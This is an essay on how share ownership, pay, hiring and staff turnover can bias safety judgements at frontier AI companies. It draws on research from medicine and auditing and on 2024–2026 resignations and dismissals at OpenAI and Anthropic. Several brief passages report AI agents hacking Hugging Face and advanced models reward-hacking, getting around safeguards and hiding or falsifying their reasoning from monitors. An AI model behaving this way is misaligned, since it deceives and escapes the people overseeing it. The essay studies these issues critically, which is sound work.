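Clarence Cook Little already believed that cancer was largely hereditary when the tobacco companies hired him, so they didn't have to change his mind. A company that hires experts who already agree with it gets favourable opinions that are sincere. It can also hire people with no settled view and give them a personal stake in one answer. Either can happen at an AI company even if its safety staff are entirely honest.

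### Heart drugs and industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. They use the history of drugs that steady an irregular heartbeat, which many heart specialists around 1980 believed would prevent heart attacks.

Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, proposed the idea in 1979 but warned that the drugs could make an irregular heartbeat worse. His group limited treatment to high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether it steadied the heartbeat, which they could show in days or weeks. A survival study took years and cost far more.

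Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth didn't change his views, and the companies kept funding him. He published a great deal and became influential. The quick measure gradually became standard, even among researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomized trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

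Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding can't affect anyone's beliefs directly, because a sceptic could say that the money must have influenced Morganroth without his noticing. In it, 20 researchers choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding it is better, with a true success rate of 50 percent against 45 percent for the drug. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think is better. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

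The researchers use different methods, so their results differ even when they test the same drug. Someone who counts a steadier heartbeat as a success might record 52 percent for a drug whose true rate is 45. Researchers also occasionally leave, and each newcomer learns a method from someone already in the field. Productive researchers train more newcomers. If E is the number of trials a researcher runs per round, the chance that a newcomer learns from researcher k is:

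P(k) = E of researcher k / total E of all the remaining researchers

The company funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points. The grant only pays for extra trials. Suppose 19 researchers remain after one leaves, and each runs 75 trials. Each has a 75/1,425, or 5.3 percent, chance of training the replacement. If the company pays one of them to run 100 more trials, that researcher's chance rises to 175/1,525, or 11.5 percent, and colleagues see more than twice as many of that researcher's results.

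Over many rounds, methods that produced results favourable to the company spread. Even small grants made the simulated field noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants reduced the likelihood further. If all the researchers used the same method, the company could not favour some over others, so its grants had no such effect.

Adding an independent funder could make things worse. In the simulation, a public agency funded anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, including trials the company had paid for. A researcher who could run 60 without company money would reach 80 with a company grant and then win public money too, while one who ran 70 alone got nothing. The field did significantly better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when it decided whom to fund.

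The simulated researchers take each other's results at face value, whereas real cardiologists can read how a colleague measured success and discount the result. The simulation shows that selection alone could have misled the field, but not how much of the actual disaster selection caused.

An AI company has more ways to select among researchers than a drug company funding university researchers, because it hires them and allocates their computing power. One researcher might test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while another wants to study how it behaves after months of working alone. Both are honest, but only the first study fits the release schedule. Its author will probably get more computing power, publish more and train more of the new hires. An outside grant-maker may then fund that researcher because of those publications, as the agency in the simulation did. Some critics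 also worry that employees made rich by Anthropic's shares will mostly fund research that assumes alignment can be solved.

### Staff turnover

Selection can change a safety team's average opinion even faster than it changes a research field. In an invented case, a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 40 are highly worried about its models. Each year 25 percent of the highly worried staff leave, and so do 10 percent of the rest. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and 30 percent of the replacements are highly worried. If W is the number of highly worried staff this year, next year's number is:

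0.75W + 0.3 × [0.25W + 0.1 × (100 − W)]

In the first year, 10 highly worried people and 6 others leave. About 5 of the 16 replacements are highly worried, so the number of highly worried staff drops to about 35. It falls to 31 after two years and 27 after three. If the rates never change, it eventually settles at about 15.

A staff survey at this company would show that the share of staff who were highly concerned had fallen from 40 percent to 27 percent, even though nobody had changed their mind and no manager had ever pressed anyone to worry less. An executive could easily take the drop as a sign that the models were getting safer.

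In this example, departures matter more than recruitment. If the replacements had been as worried as the original staff, 31 highly worried people would have remained after three years. If everyone had left at the same rate, 16 percent a year, and only the recruits had differed, there would have been 36. Recruitment matters more when a company is growing. If this company had added 100 posts in the first year and filled them from the same pool of applicants, the share of highly worried staff would have dropped to 32 percent within that year.

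Nobody has published departure rates for worried and unworried staff at a frontier AI company, and insiders' impressions are hard to reconcile. Samuel Marks says that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority. Unless the senior people joined when nearly everyone at the company was worried, this counts against the example, in which long-serving staff would tend to be less worried. Joe Carlsmith wrote when he joined Anthropic that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical leader or employee there.

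Anthropic also seems to be trying to select in the opposite direction. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. The question may put off people who mainly want to get rich. But anyone who wants the job can guess the answer the company wants, and it is easier to accept the loss of shares you don't yet own.

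### Sponsored trials

Medicine has the most evidence on what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 non-industry studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

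Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the favourable tilt in sponsored studies. The reviewers checked standard sources of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and found the sponsored studies no worse. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies, so some of the tilt came from how researchers interpreted the results.

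Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that really are better, which weakens the comparison. Oostrom (2024) addresses this by looking at double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which the sponsor varied. The manufacturer of one of the drugs funded some trials, while governments or different firms funded others. Drug Discovery News reports that the study provides strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that researchers or sponsors are less likely to publish unfavourable trials. This is also a form of selection, but of results instead of people, and it can make the published record misleading even if every published trial is honest.

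Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024) argue in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* that an assessor should not mark down a trial merely because a company paid for it. That seems fair for a single trial with sound methods, but a reader deciding whether a drug works also needs to know which trials the company never ran or never published. Similarly, even if every test in a safety report is sound, readers can't tell which tests the company left out.

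### Votes on drug committees

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, and some of the experts have financial ties to the companies involved. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011.

Members with a financial interest only in the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50 percent chance of supporting the company, the chances for these two groups would be about 60 and 83 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote measurably differently from members with no ties.

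Members with several clients may have no reason to favour any one of them. But a company presumably invites people onto its advisory board because they already like its products, and they would have voted for the drug anyway. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises the further possibility that members with industry ties know more about the drugs, and tries to estimate skill and bias separately. It is also unclear how much the biased votes matter. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports researchers' argument that they have little practical effect on committees' decisions. For example, a committee that would have voted 9 to 3 reaches the same result if one member changes sides.

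Safety staff at an AI company are closest to the members with ties to only one company, since they work for one developer and usually own shares in it. An evaluator who tests models for several rival companies is closer to the members with ties to many. Money can also reach people who look independent. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the FDA has given less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organizations take money from drug companies. In AI, the equivalent would be a non-profit whose main donors hold shares in the company it evaluates.

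### Auditors who believed their own figures

The drug trials and committee votes don't show what the experts privately believed. To test this directly, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the firm in question had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the firm's accounts 29 percent of the time, and the second group 21 percent.

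The gap is fairly small, but nobody had hired these people or would ever check their answers. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

In a second experiment, 112 paid volunteers played the buyer of a company, its seller, or an adviser to one of them. The advisers first made public recommendations and then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned extra if this estimate was close to a neutral panel's. The panel valued the company at $14 million. Despite this incentive, the private estimates averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000,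 but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's estimate.

Some advisers earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. These differences had no significant effect on their private estimates. In a third experiment all the advisers earned a fixed fee, and their private estimates still favoured their clients, so working for one side was enough to bias them.

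Money may still matter, since the volunteers had only a few dollars at stake and a safety researcher may have millions. But the experiments suggest that a researcher who gave up her shares would remain biased, because she would still work for one side, and that she would underestimate the bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction and uses it to explain why professionals often don't realize how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

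### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers tested a remedy on real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

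For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, with more accurate auditors earning more.

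The researchers also sent engineers to some of the other plants, without warning the auditors, and found that the old system hardly worked. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying.

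At the plants with assigned auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms were assigned to certain plants and chosen by others at the same time. They reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, even though the reform did not directly change anything inside them. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water and mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

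Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. But the volunteers in the adviser experiment also earned more for accuracy and stayed biased. The results probably differ because many Gujarat auditors knew their figures were false and could stop making them up. Someone who sincerely believes a biased figure can't correct it so easily. For honest safety staff, changing who selects and pays the evaluator may therefore do more than rewarding accuracy.

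In an AI version, a regulator might assign an evaluator to each new model, pay the evaluator from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The second team could check the first team's figure for how often a model evades a monitor, but not a judgement that the chance of catastrophe is low, because there is no measurement to repeat.

### Shares held by safety staff

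Safety staff who own shares in their employer can lose money by doing their jobs well. Suppose a researcher holds $3 million of shares and finds a worrying but ambiguous result. She thinks that pressing the point would raise the chance of a long delay by 20 percentage points, and that a delay would cut the share price by 10 percent. Speaking up then costs her, on average:

0.2 × 0.1 × $3 million = $60,000

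Shares also give her a reason to be careful, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers could lower the share price. But she can't lose more than $3 million, however much damage the model does to everyone else. Her shares therefore encourage her to prevent embarrassing accidents more than very large and unlikely ones.

After Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader argued that someone who helps decide how the company's model should behave should not stand to lose a fortune if the work shows that the model is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that it applied to safety staff as well as executives. He decided to take the shares anyway, for now, because the sum was "enough that I don't turn it down casually". He could give some of it away, but he also mentioned security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the possibility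 of having children. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value, and to give the shares up if he later decided he should.

An Anthropic employee who also owned shares replied that the shares hardly affected his decisions. He said he couldn't recall thinking about them when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He thought his colleagues' opinions and his secure, prestigious job biased him far more. Another reader objected that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there. The adviser experiment supports both points, since the volunteers underestimated their bias, and that bias came more from their role than from their pay.

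Some of the replies saw an advantage in employees owning shares. An employee who asks colleagues to accept a costly delay may be more persuasive if she will lose money too. This may well work inside the company, but it does little to persuade outsiders, who can't easily tell whether a warning hurts the company or helps it.

Promising the shares to charity only partly solves the problem. One employee had made a binding pledge to give away half of his shares. He said that Anthropic matches such gifts, adding three dollars for every dollar from relatively early employees and one for every dollar from later ones, up to a limit. Such a donor has less to gain personally, but he still wants the share price to rise so that the causes he cares about get more money. If the match also comes in shares, an early employee's charities lose four dollars for every dollar his own gift loses in value. He may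 also find it easier to excuse a biased judgement when the money is for a good cause.

Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove their direct stake in the company. Carlsmith was unsure about this as a general policy. If the company paid them less overall, good researchers might move to jobs that make the models more powerful, and if it paid them the same amount in cash, they could still worry about losing a large salary. Cash of equal value still seems better than stock for the people who judge whether a model is safe, because their salary doesn't drop when they report a problem, provided they keep their jobs. Anthropic already accepts this principle for its trustees, who may not directly hold its stock.

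### Salaries and the stock market listing

The pay gap between AI companies and other employers of safety researchers is poorly documented. A commenter on Carlsmith's announcement estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. The commenter also suggested that the maximum pay at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's previous employer, was much lower, but withdrew that claim because the public filing covered only some of the staff. Governments rarely pay technical staff close to $550,000.

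A pay gap like this affects where people choose to work before it influences anyone's judgement. Researchers who care a lot about money will tend to choose the companies, and those who care less will be more willing to work for an evaluator or a government. The gap also makes it harder for an employee who has bought a house on the higher salary to leave. Shares add to the difficulty, because employees usually receive them in stages and lose the rest if they go. Worried staff may therefore stay longer, which slows the decline in the staffing example, but the money also gives them a reason to keep quiet.

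Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had priced its shares at $83 each and expected trading to begin the next day. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, reports that this price values the company at $1.5 trillion. A listing lets employees see every day what their shares are worth and how the market reacts to news of a delay. It also lets them sell shares and live on the money, which may make some of them bolder.

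A listing could also lead many of the highly worried staff to leave. If half of the 27 in the example left in the year after a listing, and the other rates stayed the same, there would be about 20 at the end of that year.

The company could limit the conflict through its rules on selling shares. According to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*, Anthropic was considering in August whether to make employees sell on preset schedules, and had not announced a decision. A schedule would stop a researcher from selling just before she reported a bad result. But she could still gain by reporting it just after a scheduled sale, and she would have a stake in the price until she sold her last share. A schedule that sold the safety staff's shares quickly would help more than one that spread the sales over several years.

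### Measuring bias in safety evaluations

No study has measured how much shares, salaries or working for one side bias evaluations of AI safety. In a few cases, outsiders reached less reassuring conclusions than the company did. Examples are METR on Anthropic's August risk report and the UK AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra. Bias could explain both, but so could different tests or information. Cases where outsiders agree with a company also attract less attention.

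A company could measure part of the bias with a version of the auditor experiment. It would give its safety staff records of model tests, with anything that identified the developer removed. It would tell half of the staff, chosen at random, that the model was their employer's, and the rest that it was a competitor's. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the model was unsafe to release. If staff gave lower estimates when told the model was their employer's, the difference would show how much working for the company affected their judgement.

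Isolating the effect of owning shares would be harder. Employees with large holdings mostly joined early, when the company was smaller and its staff were perhaps more worried about safety, so comparing them with recent recruits would confuse the effect of money with the effect of who was hired and who stayed.

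## Speaking up, staying silent and resigning

An employee who thinks her company is making a dangerous mistake can say so, keep quiet or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman studied how these choices affect one another in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving "exit", whether a customer buys elsewhere or a member quits. "Voice" is any attempt to change an organization by complaining or arguing. Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their complaints and arguments time to work.

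### The threat to leave

Hirschman argued that voice carries more force when the person complaining could leave. Managers can safely ignore someone who will stay whatever they do. To put this in terms of an AI company, let c be the cost of a safety measure that a researcher demands, p the chance that she will leave if the company refuses, as its managers see it, and k what her departure would cost. A company that cared only about money would give in when:

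c < p × k

Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million, losing the employee who threatens to resign over it would cost $6 million, and managers think there is a 50 percent chance she will leave. The expected cost of refusing is then $3 million, so they adopt the measure. If they notice that most of her shares have yet to vest and lower their estimate to 20 percent, the expected cost falls to $1.2 million and they refuse. They may also refuse if a good replacement is available, because losing her could then cost less than $2 million even if she is certain to leave.

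A safety employee can carry out a threat to resign only once, and doing so may weaken the colleagues she leaves behind. Hirschman asked why the Nigerian railways ran badly even though they were losing business to trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. The lost revenue put little pressure on the railways because the government covered it. An AI company with plenty of applicants and investors is in a similar position when its most worried staff resign, and the remaining staff are also less worried on average.

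The comparison with the railways is imperfect because a customer who switches to trucks no longer has to put up with bad trains, while a researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds. This gives her a reason to stay, which gets stronger as the company gets worse. Hirschman, who explored this difference, thought the reason had some merit because somebody sensible ought to be inside when a crisis comes, but he also saw how easily people could use it to excuse staying in a comfortable job.

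### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist, worked at the State Department and the White House during the escalation of the Vietnam War. After leaving, he wrote *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) for The Atlantic, asking why so many intelligent officials had gone along with the policy. Part of his answer was the effectiveness trap, in which officials with doubts kept quiet in front of powerful colleagues, or gave way on the issue at hand, so that those colleagues would still listen to them later about something more important.

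Staying silent can look sensible each time. Suppose a safety researcher can force one confrontation before her managers stop listening to her. She values winning the current dispute at 10 and expects one worth 15 next year, with the same odds of winning. She has a 70 percent chance of still having access to the decision-makers then. Waiting looks slightly better, at 0.7 × 15 = 10.5. But this assumes she will speak up next year. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, waiting is worth 5.25, and she should speak now. If next year she sees a still larger dispute coming, the same reasoning will favor waiting again. After four such postponements, she has only a 24 percent chance of still having access.

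Staying silent to save influence for a later fight is probably a worse trap in AI than in most fields, because the later fight often is more important. Each generation of models can do more damage than the last, so before every release a researcher can truthfully tell herself that the next one matters more.

Thomson also described what he called the domestication of dissenters. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against escalation, and his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. Ball presumably felt that he had done his duty, the others felt that they had heard the opposing view, and the war continued. President Johnson nicknamed another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman, who discussed Thomson's essay in his book, pointed out that such a role makes a dissenter predictable, and that colleagues discount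 an objection they expect.

Thomson allowed that things might have got worse faster without Ball, though nobody can check this, so it doesn't follow that Ball should have kept quiet or left sooner. But the United States had more than 300,000 soldiers in Vietnam by the time he left in autumn 1966, so any restraining effect he had was small compared with the escalation he was trying to prevent.

Ball left without denouncing the war and returned to government in 1968 as ambassador to the United Nations. For *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined resignations from senior American government posts between 1900 and 1970 and found that fewer than one in ten of the officials protested publicly. Those who did were much less likely to hold high office again. In Britain, a minister who resigns in protest keeps a seat in Parliament and can return to office. Anthony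 Eden resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 and later became prime minister.

AI researchers are more like the British ministers, because they have something to fall back on. Their skills are scarce, and a company's rivals may even welcome its critics. Public protest is therefore less risky for them than for an American cabinet secretary, though many of them have much more money at stake.

### OpenAI in 2024

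Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024. He wrote in a post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, as Fortune (2024) reported. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied in a joint note that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Eleven days after his post, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to do similar work.

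On the same day, OpenAI's board announced a new Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until September, when OpenAI made it an independent committee with oversight of major releases. The resignations of Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, probably hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI was also about to train a new flagship model and might have set up something similar anyway. But OpenAI dissolved Leike's own team, and the people who might have fought for its computing power had left.

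Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had resigned a few weeks before Leike because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

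Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within about a week of her first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most former staff from the promise not to criticize it. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, though these were not tied to vested shares, and said it had been removing them since June.

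These terms had also weakened people who never left. A manager could expect an unhappy researcher to leave quietly, which removed bad publicity from k, the harm to the company from losing her. Her threat to leave and speak out was also less believable, because carrying it out could cost her a fortune. The withdrawal of the terms is the clearest concrete result of any resignation in these years, but Kokotajlo also needed a journalist with leaked documents and a company that found the terms hard to defend in public.

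William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. In September, after the change, he criticized OpenAI's safety practices before a Senate subcommittee. The timing suggests that the change may have made this possible, though he may have changed his mind about speaking for other reasons.

In August, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left. Fortune (2024) listed eight of them besides Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman, who, like Leike, went to Anthropic. Most left without protesting publicly, so it is hard to tell whether each had lost faith in the company or just received a better offer.

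### From Sharma to Coxon

A second wave of departures began in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people "loud quitting" OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, planned to study poetry after leaving. He wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to share his letter. Some public resignations have little to do with catastrophic risk. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay because the company had started putting advertisements in ChatGPT.

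Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 had far more reach. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and was leaving the industry, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. However, Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

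Coxon was therefore reporting his colleagues' beliefs and his own expectations, not exposing misconduct. Some of the public may have taken him for a greater authority than he was. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher, although he had helped to make the models more capable. That work gave him a different kind of credibility, since he could hardly have been defending the importance of a safety team of his own.

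Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Two of the three fell far below the average of about 36 million, so a person who resigns in the hope of being heard should expect an audience closer to Leike's or Sharma's. Seniority doesn't explain the difference, because Leike had led a major team and Coxon had not.

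Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more receptive by September, mainly because of the backlash against data centres. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and confirmed the warning within hours. All three explanations could be right, but the last is the most useful to someone thinking of resigning, because a colleague's support is the only one of these factors they can arrange in advance.

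Politicians responded quickly, but by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Dozens of members had called for urgent action, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a special committee, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of hurry, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The New York City Council's speaker invited Coxon to an October 5 hearing on a package of AI bills, The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported.

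Neither company immediately answered Coxon. Four days after his post, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Critics had been asking for this, among other things, but the change can't be credited to Coxon alone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and the day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist had warned that the world was unprepared and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Coxon had also urged other researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions", which they could do without quitting.

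### Benton and Robinson

About two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, Joe Benton wrote publicly about his reasons. He had planned to do so at some point, and Coxon's post led him to do it sooner. Exit can therefore encourage voice in others as well as remove it, which Hirschman's railway example doesn't show.

Benton believes that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He doesn't demand an immediate halt. He writes that even keeping progress at its current pace could be a win, and he thinks the technical means to do so can be built. He sees a lack of political will, and of legal cover for companies that agree to restrain themselves together and could otherwise face antitrust claims. He doubts that the political will can be found while outsiders can't see what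 the companies are doing, and part of his work at METR will be to change that. METR's critical review of Anthropic came out the following month, but nothing public shows that Benton worked on it. METR might well have kept a recent Anthropic employee off the review.

David Robinson knew OpenAI's release process better than Coxon or Benton did, because he had written its safety reports for 12 launches. He quit in October and told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing the safeguards afterwards. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. About six weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger safeguards but known problems, so it seems to have continued the practice he objected to. A single launch isn't enough to show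 whether he made the company any more careful.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff over confidential information. The three were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

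Each of them reported being given a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which implied he had leaked company secrets. He denied doing so. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. In a joint letter, all three also denied leaking to The Information that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor.

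OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, with violations that went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the three fired employees for their contributions to safety and denied retaliation, stating, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company also said it agreed with the employees' recommendations, which included embedding outside auditors and keeping models easy to monitor. METR declined to comment.

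According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), no outside review has tested OpenAI's account or the fired researchers' account, and OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks they mishandled. All three researchers had posted in September about safety concerns or the need to slow down. This fits retaliation but hardly proves it, because many of their colleagues were saying similar things. Both sides could be partly right, since an employer can find a real breach of policy and still punish it more harshly when the employee has been inconvenient. To settle this, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules but had not criticized the company.

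The dismissals could frighten the remaining staff even if OpenAI was entirely justified. If staff don't know exactly what their colleagues were fired for, careful people will also avoid things that may be allowed, perhaps by answering an evaluator's questions less fully. The three said in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal a week earlier. They were not neutral observers, but the fear they describe is what one would expect.

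### Legal protection

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected whistleblowers at frontier AI companies whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update anyone who uses it on their response.

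Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably wasn't among the employees SB 53 protects, although an older California law protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct to the authorities. SB 53 also doesn't protect posts on X or conversations with METR, which is neither a government agency nor part of the company. It probably did cover Korbak and Balesni, but they would still have to connect their dismissals to a report the law protects.

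Another difficulty is that much of what worries safety staff may be legal. Robinson objected to a release strategy, and Coxon to a race. An employee can try to present such concerns as a specific and substantial danger, but a lawyer for the company would reply that a general fear of superintelligence is neither specific nor tied to anything the company recently did.

European Union law is broader in some ways. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can protect someone who goes public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is at risk, but it sets stricter conditions for telling the press than for telling an employer or regulator.

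Anthropic's stock market listing may help its staff a little. American law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency. A researcher who believes the company has misled investors about the safety of its models now has a protection she lacked in October, before the listing. That protection would not help a researcher whose company described the danger to investors accurately and continued the work anyway.

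### Doubts about unreleased models

Other employees have talked to journalists anonymously instead of staying silent or resigning. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely, and that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

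The sources gave technical reasons. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch the cheating, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

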